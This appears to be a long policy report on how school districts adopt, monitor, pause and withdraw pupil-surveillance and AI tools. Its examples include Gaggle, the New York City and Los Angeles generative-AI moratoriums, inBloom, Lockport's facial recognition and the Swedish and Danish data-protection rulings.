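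Gaggle is one of the largest monitoring services, covering about 6 million pupils in 1,500 districts. Bryan and Lurye (2025) describe how it works in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*. An algorithm scans what pupils write or search for on school devices and accounts, both at school and at home. It sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to Gaggle's human reviewers, who alert the school if they think it might be serious. If the danger looks imminent, the reviewers phone school officials or, in rare cases when nobody answers, the police.

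Refusing this software can feel reckless. If a pupil dies after a board has turned it down, people will ask why, whereas a false alarm usually upsets one family and goes unreported. A principal in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that he didn't think "we could ever put a price on protecting students". Researchers who studied the software for RAND said in Time that, as parents, they too could at first see it as a "no-brainer". This fear puts pressure on schools to adopt the software whether or not it works.

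#### What is known of the benefits

Staff describe cases where monitoring helped. A Vancouver counsellor said Gaggle was good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, though pupils find ways around it once they know about it. In another Washington district, a pupil who may have been trafficked used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing that staff would read the messages. But Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that such software measurably reduces suicide or violence. The RAND researchers said no study had checked whether flagged pupils were really at risk, or counted the at-risk pupils the software missed.

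The most favourable figure comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which covers a rival product. It compared 65 counties where schools had used Beacon steadily with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic but 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties in 2021 and 2022. GoGuardian, the vendor, acknowledges that the researchers did not draw causal conclusions, but says the findings "strongly suggest" that such tools may help prevent suicide.

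That reading is generous to Beacon, because counties that bought it may also have hired more counsellors or recovered from the pandemic differently. The size of the gap is another reason for caution. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people, it would have had to cut suicides among them by more than half to lower the county's rate by 26.4%.

Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, which the reporters put at roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. Hiring a counsellor was therefore a possible alternative. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, told the reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention without enough counsellors to respond.

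#### False alarms and exposed records

Software that looks for rare dangers raises many false alarms even when it is accurate. Suppose 20 of a district's 10,000 pupils are in serious danger in a given year, and the software flags 80% of them but only 2% of the others. It will flag 16 pupils who are in danger and about 200 who are not, so about 7% of the flagged pupils will be in serious danger.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the Gaggle software sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. They also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A board could reasonably accept hundreds of awkward conversations over false alarms to prevent one death. Some school staff welcome false alarms as a chance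 to meet a pupil they didn't know.

Some alerts lead to arrest or involuntary hospitalisation. In 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates who had been teasing her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. In a lawsuit, her parents say they could not speak to her until the next day and that officers strip-searched her. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those pupils may have been in danger, but a lawyer told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

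Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that the Tennessee school had not used the product as intended, which was to catch early warning signs before police became involved. He has a point, since a new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police at once. But a board that accepts the tool's risk also accepts the risk of what its own staff and the police will do with an alert. The RAND researchers found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police at weekends and during holidays, when no staff are there to read them.

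Monitoring also creates a store of pupils' most private writing. When reporters asked Vancouver for records about Gaggle, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents. Anyone with the links could open the screenshots without a password. The files included writing about depression and abuse, and at least six pupils had potentially been outed to school officials. Gaggle now requires a login, but only after 72 hours, because it says emergency contacts need quick access on their phones before then. That leaves a specific risk for three days after each alert, which a board can put in writing and accept or refuse.

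### The lawsuits in Kansas and Arizona

The Lawrence school district signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. Student journalists objected that the software could read their confidential reporting. Administrators agreed to exempt them, but the students say the district never honoured the exemption. On 31 May 2024 their lawyer demanded that the district stop. The student newspaper The Budget (2025) reported that the district refused, and that the board voted on 8 July to renew the contract. At a meeting that month, board member Anne Costello said, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good."

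Nine current and former students sued in federal court in August 2025, alleging illegal searches and violations of press freedom. The Lawrence Journal-World reports that the district denies violating First Amendment rights and argues that the officials named in the suit have immunity. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a jury trial is scheduled for January 2027.

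A pupil at Marana High School in Arizona was at home drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it to his mother and deleted it. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) recounts that the principal phoned within the hour. The school suspended the boy for 10 days and later extended the suspension to 45, according to the federal complaint described by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

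Dunn suspects that the family has a strong case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that schools have very limited power to punish what pupils say off campus. EFF, a digital rights group, has urged the court to hold that using a school laptop does not automatically put a pupil "on campus". Patterson, by contrast, argues that school devices in general should not be used for unlimited self-exploration, since the school may be held liable if that exploration ends in a threat.

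Missing information explains Lawrence's first purchase better than its renewal. Vendors don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so a new buyer can't know them. By July 2024, though, the district had its own alerts to count and a lawyer's letter setting out the objections. It may have renewed anyway because it feared missing a threat, or because it honestly judged that the benefits were larger. Costello did at least acknowledge the trade-off, but her remark didn't specify how much harm she would have accepted or what would have changed her mind. A written risk acceptance would have recorded both. Nothing in either case points to fraud.

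### Remedies and their record

Few protections for young people who use AI have been tested. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies and found that, for most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. The remedies below rest mainly on individual cases.

The official who sponsors a tool should not also certify that its risks are acceptable. But separating the two roles achieves little if the approver sees only the sponsor's paper. The Los Angeles board was formally separate from the superintendent who championed the iPads, and still approved them too early. The experiments by Finucane and colleagues suggest also having someone write the risk report before seeing the sales presentation, which would cost little. A district with one or two technology staff could swap reviews with a neighbouring district.

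**Public votes.** In Durham, North Carolina, most staff surveyed during a pilot of Gaggle found it helpful. Then an advocate told the school board that an alert had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. A pupil said Gaggle had passed on something a classmate wrote for an assignment after the teacher, who didn't know about the pilot either, had promised confidentiality. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023. The staff surveys had missed the experiences of the pupils who bore the risk. K-12 Dive reports that RAND recommends that districts inform families and ask for their views.

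Lawrence's board also voted in public and kept the software. When the contract ended in 2025, the district moved to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote. Student journalists asked for the records, and the district tried to charge them almost $13,000. A federal judge found that the district had broken the state's open records law and ordered it to pay the students about $113,000 in legal costs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. A board can prevent a switch without a vote by voting on the practice of monitoring pupils, rather than on one brand, and requiring a new vote for any replacement.

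**Written dissent.** Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' objections never reached NASA's most senior managers. A district can prevent this by attaching objections to the board paper and requiring the approver to answer each one. The lawyer's letter in Lawrence didn't stop the renewal, but it will make it hard for the district to claim it didn't know of the objections. But staff may be afraid to sign their objections. The Vancouver counsellor who described Gaggle's strengths and limits would speak only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. Staff therefore need a way to object without going through the manager who sponsored the tool.

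ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports that parents have brought a class action against Google. Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims* reports that four pupils in Spokane, Washington, have filed a proposed class action accusing Microsoft of profiting from pupils' data. If such cases succeed, vendors will have more reason to test their products before selling them. A successful case against a vendor would not have helped the Marana pupil much, because the school suspended him.

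The effect of making a monitoring software vendor liable depends on which mistakes it pays for. A vendor that pays only for missed threats will flag more pupils, and one that pays only for false alarms will flag fewer. A contract could penalize both kinds of mistake, but someone outside the district would then have to check the count of false alarms, because the district would earn money from every alert it called false.

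## Watching tools in use, and pausing or withdrawing them

When a board accepts a tool's remaining risk, it judges the product as it is on the day of the vote, for a particular group of pupils. The vendor may change the product a week later, and teachers may start using it for something else. Someone therefore has to keep watching the tool and have the power to pause or withdraw it.

### Why an approval goes out of date

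Vendors cause many of the changes when they replace the AI model behind a chatbot, or add a chatbot to a maths program that had no AI when the district bought it. AIR's *Key Insights From a Scan of AI Tools for K-12 Teachers* (2026), from the institute that evaluated the Los Angeles iPads, reports that existing tools have often gained new capabilities. An update can reach classrooms without going through any of the earlier checks, because the district has nothing new to buy or sign.

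Teachers and pupils also use tools that nobody has approved. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) cites an NPR/Ipsos poll in which more than half of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on handling AI. These teachers may not know that a free website needs a review.

Yearly reviews are too slow to catch most changes. If a vendor can add a feature at any time, pupils will on average use it for six months before the next review. Quarterly reviews cut that to about six and a half weeks. No district can review all of its digital tools four times a year, but it could review the 30 riskiest. At two hours per review, that would take 240 hours a year, or about six weeks of one person's time.

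### What a district needs to notice and act on a problem

To monitor AI tools, a school district first needs a list of them. East Irondequoit, a district in New York State, publishes *District Approved Software That Contains AI*, which names each product, its vendor and the type of AI. To use such a list for monitoring, staff would also need to know which pupils use each product, when someone last tested it and which version they tested.

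A district also needs notice of changes. Its contract can require the vendor to announce a new AI feature 30 days ahead and keep it switched off until the district agrees. Without the second condition, the district may know about the feature in advance but be unable to keep it from pupils.

School systems need to collect incident reports centrally. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* tells parents with concerns to contact their school, its leadership team or a local education council. If five schools each hear about the same harmful answer from an AI tool, each may treat it as a one-off.

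A named person needs the power to switch off a feature without waiting for the next board meeting. It helps if the district can switch it off for one age group and keep the rest of the product. Staff should test the switch before they need it, then log in as a pupil to check that the feature is gone.

Adoption pressure can also discourage people from reporting faults. The teachers who rely on a tool are best placed to notice problems with it, but withdrawing it halfway through the year creates work for them, as it did in South Korea.

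### New York City's first block

New York City, the largest school system in the United States, has halted AI twice. In January 2023 it blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks, a few weeks after Los Angeles did the same. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that by May, New York's chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" the chatbot's potential. In August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was looking into a more permissive policy. Seven months later he launched the "Ed" chatbot.

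ChatGPT was less than six months old when Banks changed course, so nobody could have studied a full school year of its use. The block had given the city some time, but the city did not use it to write rules. Its first citywide guidance on AI came nearly three years later, and some schools wrote their own policies in the meantime, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*.

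### The draft that "missed the mark"

The March 2026 guidance sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* reports that the guidance encouraged teachers to explore AI for planning lessons and drafting messages, but prohibited it for grading, discipline and other key decisions about pupils. Almost all use by pupils was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers.

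The department had published the guidance as a draft and invited comments. In the official announcement (New York City Department of Education, 2026), the head of an advisory group on AI said that a fuller picture of the technology would come only from "deeper community engagement". The public response was mostly hostile. AIM, a coalition of parents, teachers and pupils, had been campaigning since the previous autumn for a two-year moratorium on AI in classrooms. That spring, parents demanded a moratorium at a very long meeting of the Panel for Educational Policy, the city's nearest equivalent to a school board.

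In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter to the mayor. According to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026), they objected that the guidance lacked sufficient input from parents and teachers and did not sufficiently address the privacy of pupils' data. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, delayed the guidance and admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". In July he asked principals to stop buying educational software until the rules were final, according to Chalkbeat's *Chancellor calls for pause on software purchases*.

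The purchasing pause lasted nearly two months, mostly during the summer holidays, so it caused little disruption. It was a sensible check because it kept schools from signing contracts that the new rules might soon forbid, but it didn't affect software that schools already had.

### The halt of September 2026

On 2 September, eight days before the school year began, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from preschool to eighth grade, when most are 13. It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the school system's pupils.

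High school pupils may use AI under a teacher's supervision in career courses and in five pilots, which use Quill, Edia, Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel AI-Ready Schools. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that at most 50,000 pupils, about 17% of those in high school, can take part. Each pupil may use the tools for up to 45 minutes a week, and Education Week (2026) reports a limit of five classes per school. All high school pupils must also take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong.

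The moratorium does not apply to technology that pupils with disabilities need, to some tools for pupils learning English, or to the reading and maths tests that schools must give. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, but they may not use it for grading, monitoring behaviour or writing special-education plans.

Mamdani told reporters that none of the pilot programs were chatbots. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that some include chatbots to help with reading, maths and grammar. The mayor may have meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but a parent could easily have thought he meant any chatbot.

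### The 38 flagged products

Mamdani also said that the city would withdraw more than 38 programs it had previously allowed, or disable the AI in them, but he did not name them. Reporters got the list after more than a month of requests and published it in Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list includes widely used reading and maths courses, and a chatbot that the Education Department had developed.

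They contacted the companies behind all 38 products. Several replied that their products did not use the prohibited kind of AI and that they did not know why the department had flagged them. A few had already switched off their AI features and received permission to continue. A Taiwanese digest of the story, 商傳媒's *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), gives details of individual cases.

| Product | What it does | What happened |
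|---|---|---|
| All In Learning | Assesses pupils | The company switched off AI scoring at once and stayed in more than 100 schools |
| Magma Math | Teaches maths, with AI hints | The company switched off its AI, and the department cleared the product on 5 October |
| Amira | Listens to children read and tutors them | The department barred it entirely because it cannot work without AI |
| Wordly | Translates for pupils learning English | The company says it uses no generative AI; the department flagged it anyway |
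| Read180 and Arriba la Lectura | Teach reading | The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, says they have no AI for pupils |
| "Teaching Assistant" | The department's own chatbot, built with Microsoft | The department switched it off in the six schools that had it |

The list shows how useful an off switch is and how little the city knew about its products. On 2 September the mayor's education adviser, Ailish Brady, said that Amira's AI "will be turned off" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Officials later decided that this was impossible. Amira was in 222 schools, so somebody should have checked whether its AI could be turned off before the announcement.

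A vendor's denial is not proof either. The critic Leonie Haimson warned against taking companies' word about AI features and called for an independent, more transparent review. In many of these disputes, a tester with a pupil's login could find out within an hour whether a product generates text. Borderline cases, such as translation software whose maker defines generative AI differently, would take longer to settle.

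It counts in the department's favour that it flagged its own chatbot. A reviewer who wanted to protect colleagues would have left it off.

### Why the earlier review missed them

The city had previously allowed all 38 products. Its standard review, known as ERMA, checks only data privacy and security. The school system says the review does not cover bias, fairness or whether a product teaches anything. A tutoring product that does a child's thinking could therefore pass without anyone misrepresenting it.

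Officials also admitted having little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using, and they refused to release the results of a survey on the subject. Samuels acknowledged to the radio station WNYC that schools might have more AI than the 38 products, because companies keep adding it to existing software. He said vendors "absolutely must communicate" such updates. A contract clause penalizing vendors that don't would be a stronger safeguard than this appeal.

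Missing information and a narrow review explain these approvals better than adoption pressure does. The one contrary claim comes from council member Lincoln Restler, who said that dozens of parents had complained to him about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. He said a small faction in the department was pushing the program, although the school's parents, teachers and principal did not want it. If emails confirm this, pressure overrode the people closest to the pupils. Nothing reported about the 38 products suggests fraud.

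### Los Angeles

The halt in Los Angeles was broader and more sudden. The district had voted to limit screen time a few months earlier but had no specific rules on AI. On 1 September 2026, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) described how a new committee would reconsider the use of AI in schools and how the public could help. At the committee's meeting, officials announced that software now blocked all generative AI on pupils' laptops and tablets. The moratorium lasts one year and covers about 378,000 pupils, including those in high school.

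Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that the news that the district had stopped using AI surprised the Los Angeles school board as well as parents. Campaigners who had come to ask for a halt had to rewrite their speeches on the spot to thank the district instead. A decision that surprises the elected board is poor governance, whether the district is adopting a tool or withdrawing one. San Diego's board, for example, had found out too late that it had bought AI.

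### Evidence or opposition

Public opposition triggered both halts. Merod traces them to grassroots campaigns by parents, teachers and other residents. In *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2026) likewise says that parent organising forced New York's decision.

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. That is a good reason to withhold approval. But the evidence was just as thin in March, when the department proposed to leave decisions about most pupils' AI use to their teachers, so the change by September was mainly political.

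The campaign still uncovered facts that the department's own checks had missed. The complaints parents sent to Restler were in effect incident reports, and they went to a politician because parents had no better place to send them. Questions at a Council hearing that summer revealed that the department was still working out which AI products its schools had.

A campaign can also put pressure on officials, making it personally risky to approve even a good tool, just as adoption pressure makes it risky to refuse one. Altavena (2026), in *The fight over screens in schools has no political home — yet*, found candidates from both parties attacking AI in schools before the November elections. New York's halt resembled a hurried purchase in some ways, including a public announcement before staff had worked out the details.

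A hasty, mistaken decision to stop using a tool is usually easier to undo than one to expand its use. Magma Math was back in use 33 days after the announcement, but no one can take back a leaked psychological report. However, a six-year-old who loses a year of useful reading practice may not easily catch up.

### Terms for lifting the halts

A halt works best as a check if the district states the conditions for ending it. Otherwise the decision will probably depend on who is campaigning when the year ends.

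| District | What it stopped | When the halt ends | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, and most use in high school | After the 2026–27 school year, unless the city extends it | Disabled features, reviews of purchases, and trust in schools |
| Los Angeles | Generative AI for all pupils on district devices | After one year | Blocking software on laptops and tablets |
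| Santa Fe | Amira | When the state gives direction on pupils' privacy | The district does not use the program |
| Chicago | AI products that the district has not approved | For each product, when the district approves it | A block on the district's network |

New York's policy has an end date, and a coalition of teachers, parents, pupils and experts is due to report in April 2027. The mayor said the city would extend or amend the policy according to results and feedback, but he didn't say which results would decide this. K-12 Dive lists what the city's technology review will consider, including vendors' accountability for safety, effects on teaching, earlier research and users' feedback. These criteria are sensible, but a vendor can't tell from them what score it would need to pass.

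The pilots won't fill the gap because they involve only high schools, so they cannot show whether a reading tutor helps or harms a seven-year-old. The city needs to know that before it lifts the moratorium for younger pupils. Schools also apply to take part, so the pilots will tend to include the keenest ones. The city chose the tools before it had finished developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan". The pilots had not started in early October, which left about six months before the coalition's report.

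The pilots could still provide good evidence on rare harms to teenagers. If 50,000 pupils were split evenly among the five tools, each tool would have 10,000 users. If no user of a given tool had a serious incident, the city could rule out a rate above about 0.03% for that tool over the period of the pilot, provided it recorded incidents reliably.

*LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that Los Angeles tied its halt to a review of its AI policies. This gives the district's committee a task and a deadline but doesn't specify what the maker of a tool must prove.

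Santa Fe, New Mexico, set a narrower condition for resuming use of a tool. The state required districts to use Amira for reading assessments, but parents in Santa Fe feared that the company was recording children's voices to train commercial software. On 30 July 2026 the superintendent paused the program until the state education department gave direction on privacy, according to Robbins (2026). The nearby district of Los Alamos also refused to use it. Parents' objections prompted Santa Fe's pause too, but they concerned one product and a question that could be settled with a contract and a technical inspection.

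### Whether the halts can be enforced

Los Angeles has the stronger tool because software that blocks websites on a laptop does not depend on a teacher noticing anything, and it may keep working when the pupil takes the laptop home. It does not work on a pupil's own phone, and it may also miss AI built into an approved product if the product's web address is not blocked.

New York did not clearly say how it would make schools comply. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to comply. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the city's teachers' union, objected that individual teachers would have to work out afterwards whether their software fitted the policy. He wanted the city to start with the source of the software. The city has done part of this for new purchases. Requests for educational technology under $25,000 now go through an extra review by technology, legal and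 contracts staff. Schools also may not accept free software that would otherwise cost money, which purchasing rules often fail to cover.

A month into the school year, pupils said that staff were using AI for slides, quizzes, posters and emails (Gould, 2026, *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*). One pupil returned to find a large AI-generated hawk, the school's mascot, on the wall. These uses seem to comply with the wording of the policy, which restricts pupils far more than staff. The complaints are therefore weak evidence that schools were breaking the rules, but they show that many people had expected a wider ban than the city adopted.

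### The case against the halts

Critics of moratoriums argue first that pupils will use AI anyway. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* that a pupil whose school laptop blocks AI can still open ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on a personal device. Since most pupils already use AI for homework, a school moratorium may end only their supervised use. Supporters of AI in education told Gould that school is the ideal place to learn about it, because teachers can provide safeguards, and that pupils will need the skills after they graduate.

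This objection is strongest for pupils aged about 11 to 13. Many already use AI at home, but New York's compulsory lessons on AI begin only in high school and total just 90 minutes a year. The guidance also adds little on how teachers should respond when pupils use AI to cheat at home. But home use does not justify every use at school. In the Turkish trial, pupils who practised with a standard chatbot later did worse on their exam, so adding similar unsupervised practice at school could do further harm.

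The second objection is that schools lose useful tools along with poor ones. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, called a blanket ban through middle school "not the right call". He said teachers were already using technology to create lessons for parents to use at home and to give pupils faster feedback. The policy may not affect the lessons, since teachers can still use AI for planning, but pupils are more likely to lose the faster feedback. Schools may also have to wait to buy permitted software. A deputy chancellor warned principals that the new reviews would "take some time".

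The third objection is that removing a school tool that works is unfair, because it does the most harm to children who have nothing to replace it with. Families with money can pay for a tutor or a better AI service at home. Diliberti's survey found that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their children to do the same. Casap makes this case for New Mexico in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* The state has been under a court order since 2018 to improve results for its most underserved pupils, and it turned to Amira in 2025 to help raise their reading scores. Casap compares the backlash to parents' rejection of measles vaccines.

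The comparison with vaccines is poor, because decades of evidence support vaccines and very few studies have measured what AI tools do for young children. Casap is right, though, that delay also harms pupils. That harm is hard to see, because no parent knows how well a child would have read with a tool the school no longer has. New York's exemptions reduce it for pupils with disabilities, and the exemption for required tests might cover the kind of screening that New Mexico uses Amira for. The exemptions worked less well for Wordly, a translation tool for pupils learning English, which the department flagged even though the policy makes exceptions for those pupils.

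A district could measure how much pupils lose when it withdraws an AI reading tutor. It could let a random half of the schools that want the tutor keep it under close supervision, then compare the two groups' reading scores in spring. New York had 222 schools using Amira, more than enough for a useful trial, but it withdrew the tool from all of them at once.

Campaigners think the halts are too weak. The AIM coalition had asked for a two-year halt and objects to the pilots, to staff use of AI and to the lack of measures for judging tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher who supports a longer halt, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers especially need protection because people rely on chatbots for free therapy. The coalition and the vendors would both benefit from a published test for judging tools.

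### Chicago's block on unapproved tools

Chicago avoided a general halt. Education Week (2026) reports that the school district published a guidebook on AI and in December 2025 began blocking outside companies' AI products on its network unless it had approved them. A spokesperson said the district welcomed AI while protecting pupils' basic skills and critical thinking.

The burden of proof therefore falls on each new product. A tool that passes review can stay in use while the district keeps out unreviewed ones, and there is no set date when all the excluded tools might return at once. This disadvantages small vendors and teachers who find a good new tool before the reviewers do. If reviews take months, some teachers will probably switch to their own phones, where the district cannot see which tools they use.

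Chicago's block on unapproved tools would not have solved New York's main problem, because New York had approved all 38 products. A district can block an AI feature inside an approved product only if it knows the feature exists, which depends on the inventory and on notice from vendors. New York has more leverage than most districts to get that notice. All In Learning and Magma Math removed features quickly to keep a customer with 1,600 schools, but a district with four schools might get no reply to the same demand.

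## When regulators, courts and legislatures stop a deployment

A regulator or legislature can make demands that even a large vendor has to meet. It also has fewer reasons to want a tool than a school does, because it has no lessons to cover and no grant to spend before a deadline. But some public bodies outside the schools do favor these tools. New York's education department promoted one project and approved another, and the legislature had to stop both.

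### The pupil database that New York outlawed

inBloom, a non-profit organisation, built an online store for pupils' records so that schools could combine data from different systems and connect learning apps to it. The Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation provided $100 million. By January 2013, a month before the public launch, nine states with more than 11 million pupils had signed up.

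Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan (2017), in *The Legacy of inBloom*, interviewed 18 people involved and found that federal money largely determined how fast the project moved. The Race to the Top grant programme offered states $4.35 billion, partly for data systems, and New York required districts to join its inBloom projects to be eligible for the money. Sharren Bates, who managed the product, told the researchers that she would work with states and districts in the same way again only if that money were available. The chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, was used to starting small, but the project's backers believed it had to be big from the start. This is unusually direct testimony that a grant changed how a project was launched, though it doesn't show that anyone dropped a security check.

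Parents feared that companies would get hold of their children's disciplinary, health and special-education records. Leonie Haimson, who warned New York City in 2026 against taking vendors' word about AI, was one of the leading opponents. Between April and November 2013, the number of participating states fell from nine to three. About 40 New York districts asked to leave, even if leaving cost them their federal money. Some parents sued, but a court dismissed their case in early 2014.

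The legislature then added a clause to the state budget that barred the education department from giving identifiable pupil data to any "shared learning infrastructure service provider". The text, published by the New York State Senate, defines such a provider by what it does with pupils' data, so the ban would also have covered a successor with a new name. The bill passed on 1 April 2014 and inBloom announced its closure on 21 April, according to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *InBloom background*.

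The ban came before New York had put the system into general use. It did not settle whether inBloom was unsafe, because the clause applied however secure the system was. A Microsoft director told Bulger and colleagues that inBloom had better security than most districts. The campaigners pointed out that inBloom had once stated in its privacy policy that it could not guarantee the data's security.

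### Facial recognition in Lockport

Lockport, a small district in western New York, bought software called Aegis that compares faces on school cameras with a list of barred people and looks for guns. *Smart Schools Project*, a timeline on the district's website, starts with the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012. That winter a security consultant offered the district a free risk assessment. In 2014 New York's voters approved $2 billion for school technology, and Lockport chose to spend $3.8 million of its share on security. In 2015 the consultant and the software company, who both hoped to sell Aegis to the district, tested it together at the high school.

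According to *Bottom-Up Biometric Regulation* (Coyle and Richardson, 2023), the district held its required public hearing in August 2016, during the summer holidays, and nobody commented. (Coyle works for the New York Civil Liberties Union, which later sued over the system.) The district applied for the state money in September. After nine months without an answer, it used other funds to order the software from the consultant's firm for $95,750. The state approved the project five months later.

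The purchase order, dated 23 June 2017, is direct evidence that a district bypassed a check because it was taking too long. But the check was a decision about funding, and the state later approved the project, so waiting would probably not have revealed any danger.

The state looked closely at privacy only after it had approved the money. In June 2019 the education department found that Lockport lacked the framework to protect pupils' privacy, EdScoop reported. The district then barred the system from storing pupils' data, the department gave its permission, and Lockport switched on the cameras' new software in January 2020. By then the department had a chief privacy officer, a post the legislature created after inBloom.

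This concession protected pupils' privacy but removed much of the system's supposed benefit, because software that stores no pupils' faces cannot recognise a pupil who brings a gun to school. According to Time, a later state report cited research that 70% of school shooters from 1980 to 2019 were current students. The system could still look for guns, but Vice obtained emails showing that it sometimes mistook broom handles for them. The emails also showed that the vendor had misled the district about the software's accuracy and played down how often it misidentified Black people. The district was therefore confident partly because it had bad information, though impatience may explain why it did not commission an independent test.

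A state legislator from a neighbouring area introduced a moratorium bill in March 2019. It became law on 22 December 2020, nearly a year after the system went live. Akinyemi (2021), in *Regarding Chapter 2 of the Laws of 2021*, told schools to stop using almost all biometric technology, which identifies people by their faces, fingerprints, voices or other physical traits. The law barred any new authorisation before July 2022 and required a state study first, which appeared in August 2023.

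The following month the state's education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools and let each school decide whether to use other biometric tools. Her order (New York State Education Department, 2023) cites possible higher error rates for children and people of colour, and how little information there was about real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence. According to *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (Foss, 2023), the moratorium made the civil liberties union's lawsuit moot, so it never produced a ruling on whether the state had been right to approve the system.

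Lockport was the only public school district in the state to use facial recognition for security, according to Government Technology's *Lockport to Abide State Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools* (2023). The moratorium may have prevented at least one more purchase, because the superintendent of nearby Depew had shown interest in the same system.

### Taking attendance by camera in Skellefteå

A school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, used a camera for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils as they entered a classroom. The municipal board in charge said that taking attendance by hand took 10 minutes per lesson and that the technology would save the school 17,280 hours a year, which implies more than 100,000 lessons a year. The regulator's decision, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), mentions no measurement behind the board's claim.

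The Swedish data protection authority learned of the pilot from the press and found several breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Parents had consented, but the authority ruled the consent invalid because pupils depend on the school for their grades and future prospects. It also noted that a school can take attendance in less intrusive ways. The GDPR makes no exception for pilots, so a district has to meet its requirements before any pupil takes part.

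The board had kept the data in a locked cupboard, on a computer with no internet connection. But it had relied on the vendor's description of these precautions to conclude that it needed no special risk assessment, and it had not properly considered whether it should collect the pictures.

A Swedish authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) for using facial recognition and warned that further use would probably be illegal. A court upheld the fine on appeal, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). A court in Marseille also ruled against facial recognition gates at two French high schools.

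Nothing in the Swedish decision suggests that the board rushed because of a deadline or a rival's purchase. The promised time saving gave it a motive, but a misunderstanding of the law better explains why it went ahead. Melander (2019), in *Sanktionsavgift för skola som använde ansiktsigenkänning*, points out that the school could have avoided the fine by consulting the regulator first. Under the GDPR, the regulator normally has eight weeks to reply to a consultation request and can take six more.

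### Google's products in Denmark and the Netherlands

In 2019 a father in Helsingør, Denmark, found his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube after a friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message, according to The Local (2024). The father's complaint led to a broader question about what Google did with data from pupils who used its Chromebook laptops and Workspace software.

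The Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, criticised Helsingør municipality in September 2021 and ordered it to assess the risks. On 14 July 2022 the authority found that the municipality still did not comply and banned it from using Google Chromebooks and Google Workspace. Corrales Compagnucci (2024), in *Danish DPA Banned the Use of Google Chromebooks and Google Workspace*, writes that Helsingør had until 3 August to stop. The authority upheld the ban on 18 August and suspended it on 8 September. By then the municipality had identified uses that were illegal and risks that it had not properly assessed or reduced, according to Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education*.

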